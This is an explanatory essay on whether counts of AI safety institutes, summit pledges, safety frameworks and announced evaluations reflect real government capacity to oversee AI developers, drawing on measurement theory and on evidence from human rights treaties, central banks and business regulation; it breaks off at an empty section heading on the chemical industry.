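# Do counts of AI safety institutes and pledges measure real oversight capacity?

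## What is AI oversight, and what do people count to measure it?

AI oversight is the work of finding out what AI developers and their models are doing, judging whether it is acceptable, and changing it if it is not. Oversight capacity is an overseer's ability to do this work. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies build. Capacity is hard to see from outside, so governments, journalists and the makers of governance trackers (datasets, indexes and scorecards that record or rank AI policies) tend to count what is easier to see, such as how many countries have an AI safety institute, how many companies have signed a pledge, and how many models a government has tested.

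An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. The United States has had one since 2023, inside its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A count of institutes has recorded one for the country ever since, which misses changes in the institute's name, mission and staffing. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name matches President Trump's order to call AI "super intelligence" across the government, which *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covered at NASA. The mission now includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, according to NIST's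 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. By November 2026, people had left, the institute had no permanent director, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

The institute has also lost some of its freedom to publish. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. NIST's publications list shows assessments of Chinese models and draft guidance since then, so the pause was not total. Throughout these changes, the institute still counted as one in tallies of AI safety institutes.

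A count measure records only whether something exists or how many there are. A capacity measure records what an overseer has or does, such as its technical staff, its spending or the orders it has issued. People use counts as a proxy, or stand-in, for capacity, which is harder to measure. How good a proxy counts are depends partly on the overseer, because overseers work in very different ways.

### Who oversees AI developers

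Safety institutes get most of the attention, but they have little power to give orders. The UK's AI Security Institute, renamed from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, is a research organisation within a government department. It has no direct regulatory powers, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, and neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to its American counterpart. Both institutes rely on developers' voluntary cooperation to test models.

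Regulators hold the legal power. The European Commission enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block access to two models from the developer Anthropic, Mythos and Fable, before access reopened. The US institute is part of the same department, but according to Transformer it was only marginally involved in the decision.

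Security agencies have taken on a larger role since the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of June 2026. It makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order cannot be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit.

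Courts get involved when somebody sues, usually after the event. People can also sue the overseers. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project brought a freedom of information lawsuit and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026 over documents about the voluntary testing framework. But the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

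The remaining overseers are outside evaluators, such as the research nonprofit METR, and the companies themselves. They do a lot of the everyday oversight, since a developer sees its own model first and chooses who else may examine it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) complains that safety claims about AI "still rely entirely" on evaluations by companies or by vendors that companies select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because two governments run their own tests. But those tests also depend on the developer's consent, so a weaker form of the complaint holds. US policy also leans toward having companies oversee themselves. In September 2026 Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and as of early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them,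 ABC News reported.

### Six parts of oversight capacity

To learn what a developer is doing, judge it and change it, an overseer needs several things together:

- Expert staff, who can run tests on frontier models and make sense of the results. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, including senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- Money, for salaries and computing power. The US institute's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to ABC News.
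- Access to models and to information about them. Developers "frequently" give the US institute versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which lets testers see what a model can do when nothing makes it refuse.
- Legal authority, the power to demand information or to stop something. The Commerce Department could block Mythos and Fable with export controls, a power that the institute's own voluntary agreements do not give it.
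- Independence from the companies under scrutiny, and from politicians with a stake in the answer. The administration was planning to move three senior officials of the US institute to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information.
- A record of using all this. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6 and with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US institute, as Transformer noted.

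The list includes the record of use because the other five items describe only what an overseer could do. Outsiders can't tell whether a power that has never been used would work.

Strength in one part of oversight does not make up for the lack of another. The export controls illustrate this. The US institute has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and it seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. The department above it had the legal power. Yet Transformer concluded that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. This is a reporter's reconstruction of a closed process, so the details may be wrong. If it is roughly right, the government had expertise and authority in one department but did not connect them.

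The parts can also conflict. Critics of the institute's new ties to the White House worry that officials there could alter or mute its findings to suit the tech industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more funding. A White House official gave The Information a more practical reason for the ties, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been going badly. They could all be right, in which case the institute would lose independence and gain influence, and whether its capacity rose or fell would depend on how much one values each.

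### Four things that people count

Official announcements and trackers mostly count four things: institutes, signed commitments, safety frameworks and announced evaluations. Institutes are the most visible. Signed commitments include declarations that governments endorse at summits and voluntary commitments by companies, which are public promises that no law requires a company to make or keep. A safety framework is a document in which a company sets out how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do if those risks reach set levels. Announced evaluations are tests that a government or company says have happened or will happen. Pre-deployment evaluations, which happen before the public can use a model, attract the most interest.

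All four grew in number around a series of international summits, the first of which was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK launched its institute there, and four major developers agreed to open their systems for testing before release. Three of the developers had not yet given the UK institute that access by late April 2024, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

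The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced much more to count. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and those that had not yet published a safety framework promised to do so before the next summit. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it "a world first to have so many leading AI companies" agree to the same commitments. The UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, also quoted people who saw the signatures as a beginning. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. This is a fair argument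 for signatures, which give outsiders something to hold a company to, but it makes their value depend on somebody checking.

Governments also made an agreement in Seoul. The headline figure in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* was the 27 nations that agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks. The third summit took place in Paris in February 2025. Just before it, on 7 February, the UK government added more organisations to the list of companies behind the Seoul commitments. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom, which have the two best-known institutes, did not.

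New Delhi hosted the next summit in February 2026. On 21 February, its declaration had 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations. Samaja's *91 countries, global bodies endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that the total reached 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. A summit text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs refers to "voluntary and non-binding guidelines and principles". The apparent growth from 27 to about 60 to 91 is weak evidence of how widely governments agree, because the texts covered different subjects and the last figure includes organisations that are not countries. It is even weaker evidence of what any government can do to a developer.

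### The international network of institutes

In Seoul, ten countries and the EU also agreed to set up a network of AI safety institutes, according to the UK government's *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. Sunak again treated the spread of institutes as an achievement. After the UK decided to create its institute, he said, "numerous countries followed suit", and with a network "we can continue to make international progress on AI safety" (Jersey Evening Post, *Safety institutes to form 'international network' to boost AI research and tests*).

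The network began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Within a single year, the UK institute, the US institute and the network they both belong to had all dropped the word "safety" from their names. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

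The network's ten members have different powers. The EU takes part through the Commission's AI Office, which can enforce the AI Act, while the UK and US institutes rely on cooperation. France is a member in its own right and also belongs to the EU. The network does produce some substantive work. It completed its first guidance document for outside evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and drawing out what a model can really do. The French institute published a companion piece on what evaluators should prioritise when time, computing power, access and expertise are short, as they evidently still can be for network members.

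### Counting evaluations

Evaluations are the newest of the four counts and the hardest to define, because nobody has settled what counts as one evaluation. In May 2026 the US institute announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said the institute had completed "more than 40 such evaluations", some of them on unreleased models. Digital Policy Alert's tracker lists the announcement as a single entry, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The same activity can therefore be counted as one event, three agreements or more than forty evaluations. Readers cannot tell from any of these numbers how long a test took, what the testers could see, or whether a developer changed anything afterwards. Outsiders cannot easily check the total either, since the institute's public list names only a handful of model assessments.

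Counts can also understate oversight capacity. Much of the work that the June 2026 executive order gave to the NSA is classified. If the agency becomes very good at testing frontier models, American oversight capacity will rise, but a count of institutes or published evaluations will barely change. Secrecy also has a drawback, because other people use the results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, made this argument in a letter to the White House, which his office released in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and asked that CAISI be free to publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help researchers and companies outside government monitor frontier AI.

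## When is a count a fair stand-in for capacity?

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what its users want to know. What they want to know about is called the construct, and it usually cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the examples of socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Researchers often use income as a proxy for status, and many American school districts use changes in students' test scores as a proxy for teacher effectiveness. Each proxy depends on an assumption about how it relates to the construct. Anyone who treats income as status, for example, assumes that a well-paid plumber always ranks above a badly paid judge.

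Oversight capacity is also a construct, and inferring more oversight from more institutes requires assumptions. One is that having an institute improves a country's ability to learn what developers are doing, judge it and change it. Another is that each institute improves that ability by about the same amount. Jacobs and Wallach recommend stating and testing such assumptions before using the numbers.

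The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out how to validate a measure when the construct cannot be observed directly. As *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarises their argument, researchers have to check the measure against other things that theory connects to the construct. The measure should rise and fall with those things, which is convergent validity. It should also be more than a copy of something else, which is discriminant validity. A measure of trust, for instance, should not simply reproduce income. To test convergent validity for institutes, researchers could check whether countries that have one also have more technical staff, deeper access to models and more enforcement actions. To test discriminant validity, they could check whether a list of institutes is more than a list of rich countries.

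*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries on six dimensions of readiness for severe AI risks. Countries had made the most progress on institutions and organisation, and were weaker on technical evaluation, on verification and compliance, and on accountability. A count of institutions could therefore overstate every country's capacity, but it would still rank countries correctly if institutions were ahead of evaluation by the same distance everywhere. High-income countries also did better overall, so a count may fail the discriminant check by mostly following wealth, in which case it would add little to a table of national incomes.

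### Four conditions for a fair count

A count can work as a proxy for capacity if the thing counted is hard to create without capacity, the units are similar enough to add up, nobody creates units just to raise the count, and some cases have the thing while others lack it.

A count is a better stand-in for capacity when the things counted are hard to produce. A team that can find dangerous capabilities in a new model is hard to fake, while a signature on a declaration needs little more than a minister's approval. Institutes fall somewhere between the two. Those in the international network have an average budget of $10 million and a few dozen staff, according to *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026). Budgets vary widely, and the UK institute has about eight times the average. But many governments could afford $10 million to be included in the count, even if they didn't intend to oversee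 anyone.

Counts more obviously fail the test of comparability. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that the early institutes in the UK, the US and Japan cannot impose sanctions or make a company pause a release, yet a count gives each the same weight as the EU's AI Office. Sources even disagree about the size of the network, which *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* puts at eleven members and the UK government at ten.

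When people create units for the sake of the count, the resulting errors all go in the same direction. Jacobs and Wallach explain this with a person's height. Each measurement equals the true height plus an error, and the average of many measurements approaches the true height if the errors average out to zero. Errors made with a ruler roughly do, but errors on dating websites don't, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Collecting more profiles therefore doesn't correct the average. Governments that announce institutes and companies that sign pledges are in a similar position, because they too know what their readers hope to see.

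Finally, a count is useful for comparison only if it differs between the parties being compared. If every leading developer signs the same commitments, the signatures don't help an outsider decide which of them to worry about.

### A worked example

Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries have high oversight capacity, and that 19 of those 20 have an institute. Whether having an institute is good evidence of high capacity then depends on how many of the 80 low-capacity countries also have one.

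| Invented figures for 100 countries | 10% of low-capacity countries have an institute | 60% of low-capacity countries have an institute |
|---|---|---|
| High-capacity countries with an institute | 19 | 19 |
| Low-capacity countries with an institute | 8 | 48 |
| All institutes | 27 | 67 |
| Chance that a country with an institute has high capacity | 70% | 28% |
| Chance that a country without one has high capacity | 1% | 3% |

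The 70% is 19 divided by 27, and the 28% is 19 divided by 67. Bayes' rule gives the same answers and shows more clearly why they differ. Before anyone checks for an institute, the odds that a country has high capacity are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Finding an institute multiplies those odds by the rate of institutes among high-capacity countries divided by the rate among low-capacity countries. In the first column, the multiplier is 95/10, or 9.5, which raises the odds to about 2.4. In the second, it is 95/60, or about 1.6, which raises the odds only to about 0.4. That moves the probability of high capacity from 20% to just 28%, so counting institutes is hardly worth the effort in this case.

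The total is also a misleading measure of how far AI oversight has spread. It more than doubles between the columns, from 27 institutes to 67, although no country has gained any capacity.

In both columns, a country without an institute almost certainly has low capacity, but this assumes that nearly every capable country has one. Suppose instead that only 60% of capable countries have one, because the others leave the job to an ordinary regulator or a security agency, and that 60% of low-capacity countries also have one. The multiplier is then 1, and the chance of high capacity is 20% whether or not a country has an institute.

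### How counts and capacity come apart

Several processes could push the share of low-capacity countries with an institute from 10% towards 60%. One of the oldest accounts comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), they argued that organisations build elaborate formal structures, which their daily work often ignores, to gain legitimacy. An organisation with the offices, programmes and procedures that society considers proper wins support and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not those structures help it do its job.

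Proper procedures often get in the way of the work, so organisations separate the two, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers leave goals vague, hand the work to professionals and avoid collecting data on results. "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients", as they put it. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments tend to accept credentials at face value, because an inspection would imply that somebody might be acting incompetently or in bad faith.

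If decoupling is at work in AI oversight, information about results should be harder to find than information about structures, and there are signs that it is. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses to give the UK institute early access to a model. The public can therefore count announced tests but not refusals. The gap is only partial, since the same paper rates the institute's accountability as adequate, citing its published evaluation reports and open-source testing software. The American evidence is more troubling. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026), in *Between Niti and Nyaya*, cite a review of public records that could confirm the implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements. Agencies may have met some of the others without publicly documenting it, but a tally of requirements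 would count all 45 whether or not they were met.

Decoupling explains how an organisation lives with a gap between form and work. A related idea, isomorphic mimicry, explains why the same form turns up in one country after another. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term for organisations that adopt the outward shape of successful organisations elsewhere and so camouflage the fact that they do not function. Their examples come from development aid:

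- In the Solomon Islands, a foreign assistance mission paid for a modern courthouse. It saw use twice in its first year, while a backlog of 800 cases grew.
- Mozambique's system for managing public money scored better than that of any African country except South Africa and Mauritius. On the parts of the assessment that covered laws and formal procedures it averaged a B, and on the parts that covered practice it averaged a C.
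- In rural India, researchers found in 1996 that 48% of teachers were absent. The government launched a large programme in 2001 with bigger budgets, more teachers and more training. Enrolment rose and many buildings improved. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48%.

Under the condition about cost, a thing is good evidence of capacity only if an overseer without capacity would struggle to produce it. The courthouse cost millions of dollars but does not meet this condition, because donors paid for it and building it required no working justice system.

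Pritchett and colleagues argue that incentives can keep state capacity weak for decades. An organisation can earn legitimacy by getting results or by resembling organisations that get results elsewhere, and if funders reward the resemblance, imitation is the safer choice. On an index of bureaucratic quality, the median country made no progress between 1985 and 2009. The spread of AI safety institutes after Britain created its own could reflect either mimicry or real learning, and we cannot tell which from the number of institutes.

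Pritchett and colleagues accept, however, that copying works well for problems with a universal technical solution, such as vaccines. Part of AI testing is like this. The UK institute's testing platform, Inspect, is free for anyone to use, so a new institute elsewhere can gain some real testing ability as well as copy the organizational form. But it cannot copy the UK institute's relationships with developers in the same way, and software cannot give it the legal power to delay a release.

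In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about schools in 1976. Test scores can be a good guide to achievement when teachers aim at general competence, but they lose their value once the scores become the goal.

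This suggests that a count can start as a good proxy and get worse. Britain and the United States created their institutes in 2023, before there was a list of institutes to join. Their decisions were probably better evidence of serious intent than creating another institute would be today, now that membership of a network brings some prestige. Summits create a similar incentive to collect signatures. The UK government added names to the Seoul commitments just before the Paris summit. The timing is consistent with officials wanting a larger number to announce, but the summit may also have given slow signatories a deadline.

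### Can more governance mean less control?

Decoupling implies that extra structures may add nothing. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, makes the bolder claim that they can take control away. As regulatory pressure grows, Frimpong argues, organisations may become more visibly governed while losing control of their AI systems. The paper proposes four mechanisms:

- Authority fragments across departments. In a bank that uses AI to approve loans, separate teams may handle the technology, the regulations, the legal liability and the data, and none of them clearly has the power to stop the system.
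- Organisations add committees and ethics policies that look responsible but have no veto.
- Control moves to the outside vendors that supply the models and the compliance tools.
- Layers of review slow everybody down when a quick decision is necessary.

In the worked example, decoupling lowers the multiplier towards 1, at which point an institute is no evidence of capacity either way. Inversion could push the multiplier below 1, and another committee would then be a reason to lower one's estimate of capacity.

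The paper offers no data to support this. Frimpong describes it as conceptual work that builds a theory. It sets out six propositions for others to test and says the hypothesis "needs systematic empirical testing". It does draw on a survey by Frimpong and Botchey (2026), *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, which gathered answers from senior staff at 351 organisations. Of the 285 who answered a question about authority, 58 reported that their organisation's most senior AI governance role could veto or approve AI systems. Another 113 called the role advisory, 56 said it was limited to documentation or compliance, 39 called it symbolic, and 19 were not sure.

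These answers are decent evidence of decoupling, because they show that many organisations have the job title without the power. The survey can't show inversion, which would mean that organisations lost control as their rules multiplied, because it was run only once. Its sample was also not random. A committee without a veto may also be better than no committee.

The closest support for the idea that formal structures can do harm comes from public finance. Officials in Mozambique told researchers that the country's impressive new budget laws were part of the problem, because they required management skills that ministries did not have. This makes such harm plausible, but it is testimony from one country and does not concern AI.

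Frimpong's hypothesis also concerns organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, and applying it to governments that oversee developers would need further argument. Nothing suggests that having an institute made the Commerce Department less able to act, so the American export controls are not evidence of inversion. Inversion is worth testing, but for now decoupling is the better-supported reason to distrust a count.

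### Two opposite errors

A count can include bodies that can do very little and omit others that have power. As an example of the first problem, *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* complains that the institutes in the international network have no mandate to monitor AI systems already in use. That is too sweeping for the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, but it is a fairer description of an institute that mainly runs tests with developers' permission. Somebody who reads "ten members" as ten bodies watching over AI in general will overestimate how much oversight there is.

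North Carolina has an example of each error. Gaikwad and colleagues studied its rules for the government's own AI systems, using 49 documents from 19 states and interviews with nine members of its AI council. One of the state's documents directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but specifies that it creates no enforceable right. A tally of AI notice rules would include it, although a person who received no notice could not use it to complain. People who apply for public assistance can appeal through a county hearing, a state hearing and the courts, but a tally of AI rules would omit this right because it comes from an ordinary welfare statute. The right to appeal is an imperfect protection, since people who do not know that AI was involved have little reason to mention it in an appeal, but it has legal force that the notice rule lacks.

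American export controls and the NSA's classified testing are the obvious powers over AI developers that a count of AI institutes would miss.

Correcting for overcounting can make undercounting worse. Gaikwad and colleagues use a stricter rule than most, counting an arrangement only if it creates a binding duty. This excludes statements of intent, but it would also exclude the UK institute, despite its expertise. And no rule about what to include can help with powers that the person counting never thought to look for.

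The two errors also lead to different policy mistakes. A government that overestimates its institutes may relax too early, while one that overlooks its existing regulators may build a new body for a job they could already do.

### The case for counting

Counts are inexpensive, and anybody can check them. They are also what statisticians call reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree. Two people who look up whether Kenya belongs to the international network will get the same answer, but they may disagree about how skilled its testers are. These advantages hold whether or not a count meets the four conditions, because they do not depend on any link with capacity. They make a count a sensible place to start when there is no time or money for anything better. The claim that counts make countries comparable is weaker, because the institutes differ so much in power.

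Another argument is that a body must exist before it can grow. A new institute gives a government somewhere to put experts, money and perhaps legal powers later. *Signals in the Noise* describes how the UK institute, for example, started without binding powers but still built enough trust with leading developers to test models before release. The paper also warns that such closeness can make an overseer reluctant to be tough.

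This argument holds mainly for countries that have no institute and no other body that could do the work. It is fair to conclude that their capacity is low. Having an institute does not show that capacity is high, because an institute can also shrink, as the American one has. Pritchett and colleagues also warn of "premature load bearing", in which funders and governments give a young organisation such unrealistic tasks that it fails and loses support. An institute with a few dozen staff and a duty to assess every frontier model would be at risk of this.

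The argument that a promise gives critics something to cite holds up best, because it works even if the number of promises is a poor measure of capacity. North Carolina's plan for AI in government is only advisory, but every recommendation in it has a named owner and a date. It calls for a public feedback system to be in place by December 2026, so a journalist or legislator can ask whether that has happened. One commitment with a date and a responsible official is more useful to a critic than 91 endorsements of a vague declaration, so the argument supports reading promises more than it supports counting them.

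Promises can also influence the people who make them. Staff who publicly commit themselves to an organisation's image often work hard behind the scenes to make it true. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence and good faith behind formal structures are "in no way fraudulent", though they are sometimes read as calling those structures a sham. They took no position on whether decoupled organisations are worse for society overall.

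The opposite effect is also possible. A public plan and a list of AI systems may win people's trust before anyone has a way to challenge a decision, which could weaken the pressure to provide one. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk to test, not a finding. After only three years of AI summits, it is hard to judge whether early promises lead to later action or replace it, though researchers who study treaties and central banks have had decades of evidence.

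## What happened when other fields counted treaties, laws and agencies?

Researchers have compared formal commitments with actual behaviour in human rights, central banking, business regulation and the chemical industry, and more loosely in cybersecurity. In all of these fields, treaties, statutes and pledges were easy to count, and there was also separate evidence of what governments and companies did. Little such evidence exists yet for AI oversight.

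### Human rights treaties

In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) asked whether countries that ratify human rights treaties, formally agreeing to be bound by them, go on to treat people better. The data covered 166 countries over nearly 40 years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. To measure torture, a researcher read the US State Department's annual human rights reports and rated each country from 1 (little or no torture) to 5 (widespread torture).

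On a plain comparison, countries that had ratified a worldwide treaty had better average ratings than countries that had not, but the gap was sometimes tiny. Members of the UN Convention against Torture averaged 2.70 for torture, and non-members averaged 2.76. The convention also has an optional provision, Article 21, under which a country allows other members to file complaints against it. Hathaway's figures for countries that scored at least 6 out of 10 for democracy show how differently the two commitments worked:

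| Torture rating | Had ratified the convention | Had accepted Article 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 (widespread) | 51% | 2% |

The multiplier from the previous section's worked example can also be calculated for the best-rated countries and the worst-rated ones, where torture was widespread. For ratifying the convention, which is a promise not to torture, it is 49/51, or about 1, so ratification does not help to tell the two groups apart. For accepting Article 21, which lets other countries complain, it is 42/2, or 21, because almost none of the worst-rated countries accepted it.

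Article 21 may predict good behaviour without causing it. Once Hathaway allowed for other influences, countries that had accepted it did no better than expected, perhaps because countries with good records are more willing to accept it. Acceptance can still be a guide to where torture is rare, but we can't conclude that persuading more governments to accept Article 21 would reduce torture.

Those other influences included wealth, war, democracy and a country's record the year before. Once the analysis accounted for them, ratifying a worldwide treaty usually made no detectable difference. The exceptions were some versions of the analysis for genocide and torture, in which countries that had ratified did worse than expected. Among the most democratic countries, ratification was associated with better records on genocide and women's representation but a worse record on torture.

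Hathaway's explanation is that governments get credit for ratifying a treaty when nobody checks what they do next, so ratifying can relieve the pressure for real change. Hathaway also warns that countries with bad records might be more eager to ratify, and that monitors might simply find out more about countries that join.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, which covered six UN treaties and 153 countries from 1976 to 1999. They rated governments on political murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. Countries that had ratified more treaties were more repressive, even after allowing for income, trade, population, democracy and past repression. In their model, an average autocracy with no links to international nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) had a 32% chance of "widespread" repression, the middle of five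 categories, if it had ratified none of the treaties, and a 46% chance if it had ratified all six.

More hopefully, the same study found that countries whose citizens belonged to more international NGOs were less repressive. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argued that activists were using the treaties to put pressure on governments. If they are right, a promise that a government made for show could still cause it trouble later. The evidence is indirect, because the study counted membership of international NGOs in general and did not observe activists citing treaties. Such membership may also partly reflect how open a society is.

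Both studies rely on ratings drawn from monitors' reports, and monitors have changed what they expect of governments. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argues that this change hides real improvements. If monitors become stricter while countries ratify more treaties, treaties will seem to be associated with more abuse even if governments are behaving better. After adjusting the ratings for this change, Fariss found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights. Consistent with this objection, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that the harmful effect of treaties was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

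The claim that treaties make abuse worse therefore looks weak. Stricter monitoring might also have distorted the table's ratification column, but it is less likely to explain the steep fall in the Article 21 column.

### Who makes a treaty work

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), the best-known reply to the pessimists, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that ratifying human rights treaties led to better practices on average. The gains were largest in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. Governments have little reason to police how other governments treat their citizens, so a treaty's effect depends on whether those citizens, who have the most at stake, use it.

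Citizens need both a motive to campaign for the rights in a treaty and a chance of success, and in countries in transition they have both. In a stable democracy they can make themselves heard, but they already have most of those rights and so have little reason to campaign. In a stable autocracy they have every reason to campaign but little hope of winning. Simmons supported this argument with statistics on several kinds of rights and with case studies, including campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia.

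Simmons later tested whether people care about such promises. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) describes surveys between 2005 and 2011 in which well-informed people in the United States and Colombia answered a question about limits on the psychological abuse of detainees. A randomly chosen half also read that the Convention against Torture outlaws such abuse and that their country had ratified it. The results suggested that people who know about a legal commitment hold their government to it. This is direct evidence for one step in the argument, but answering a survey takes much less effort than running a campaign or bringing a lawsuit.

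Simmons calls the overall evidence "pretty compelling" and says much research remains to be done. The studies disagree about where treaties help. Hathaway found the encouraging exceptions among full democracies, Simmons found the largest gains in countries between democracy and autocracy, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found much the same pattern in democracies and autocracies. The studies agree more closely that a treaty's effect depends heavily on people outside the government who are able to use it, which is useful for judging AI pledges.

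### Central banks

Governments are often tempted to make the central bank print money or keep interest rates low, which can cause inflation. Many have passed laws to protect the bank's independence. These laws are fairly easy to score, but a governor who ignores the finance minister may still lose their job.

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries (21 industrial and 51 developing) across four decades from 1950. They scored each law from 0 to 1 on 16 items. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years earned a 1, and one of less than four years a 0. Limits on lending to the government made up half of the total weight, and the governor's position, control of monetary policy and the bank's stated objectives made up the rest. They scored only what the laws said,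 not how governments applied them, so that they could measure practice separately.

The study's main measure of practice was how often the central bank governor changed. It also used a questionnaire, which monetary specialists answered for 23 countries. More legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. Only the central banks of West Germany and the Philippines had an unequivocal legal mandate for stable prices, so anyone who read only that part of the law would have rated the two the same.

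Cukierman and colleagues gave two reasons why laws can mislead. No law can specify who decides in every possible situation, so custom or power politics fills the gaps. Even where a law is explicit, a government may not follow it.

The turnover of governors is also an imperfect measure of independence. A governor who does whatever the finance minister wants may stay for years and so look independent. High inflation may also get governors fired, in which case turnover is partly a result of inflation. *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001) tested the measure on a new and very large sample of countries, with data from the 1990s included. Once the analysis controlled for other influences on inflation, turnover was often not statistically significant, and where it was, the result depended on including countries with high inflation. Measuring practice improved on reading statutes, but it did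 not produce a dependable indicator for developing countries in general.

### Business rules

From 2003 the World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. Its staff asked lawyers and other experts how long a standard firm that followed the law would need to complete procedures such as getting a construction permit. In separate surveys, the Bank asked managers how long the procedures had actually taken.

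Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared the two sources on construction permits, operating licences and imports. The legal times were a poor guide to what firms reported. Firms often finished much faster than the law implied, and their experiences varied widely within the same country. Where rules were strict and the state was weak, they argued, the rules mainly created opportunities for deals. A firm with the right connections could get a permit in days while another waited months.

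The comparison is inexact because the index described a hypothetical company that obeyed every rule, while the surveys described real companies of many sizes. The surveys would also have no waiting times from firms that gave up on a permit or built without one. These differences could explain some of the mismatch, but the index is still a poor description of what a typical firm would face.

Another weakness of the index was that governments cared about their rank. The Bank ended Doing Business in September 2021 after it found irregularities in the data for the 2018 and 2020 editions. An outside law firm's review concluded that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior Bank leaders, raising its rank from 85th to 78th. One of the leaders criticised in the review rejected its conclusions. The organisation that compiled the index had therefore come under pressure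 over the result, in addition to the more familiar problem under Goodhart's law of governments changing their rules to suit an index. The Bank's replacement, Business Ready, combines expert opinion with surveys of firms.

### The chemical industry's pledge

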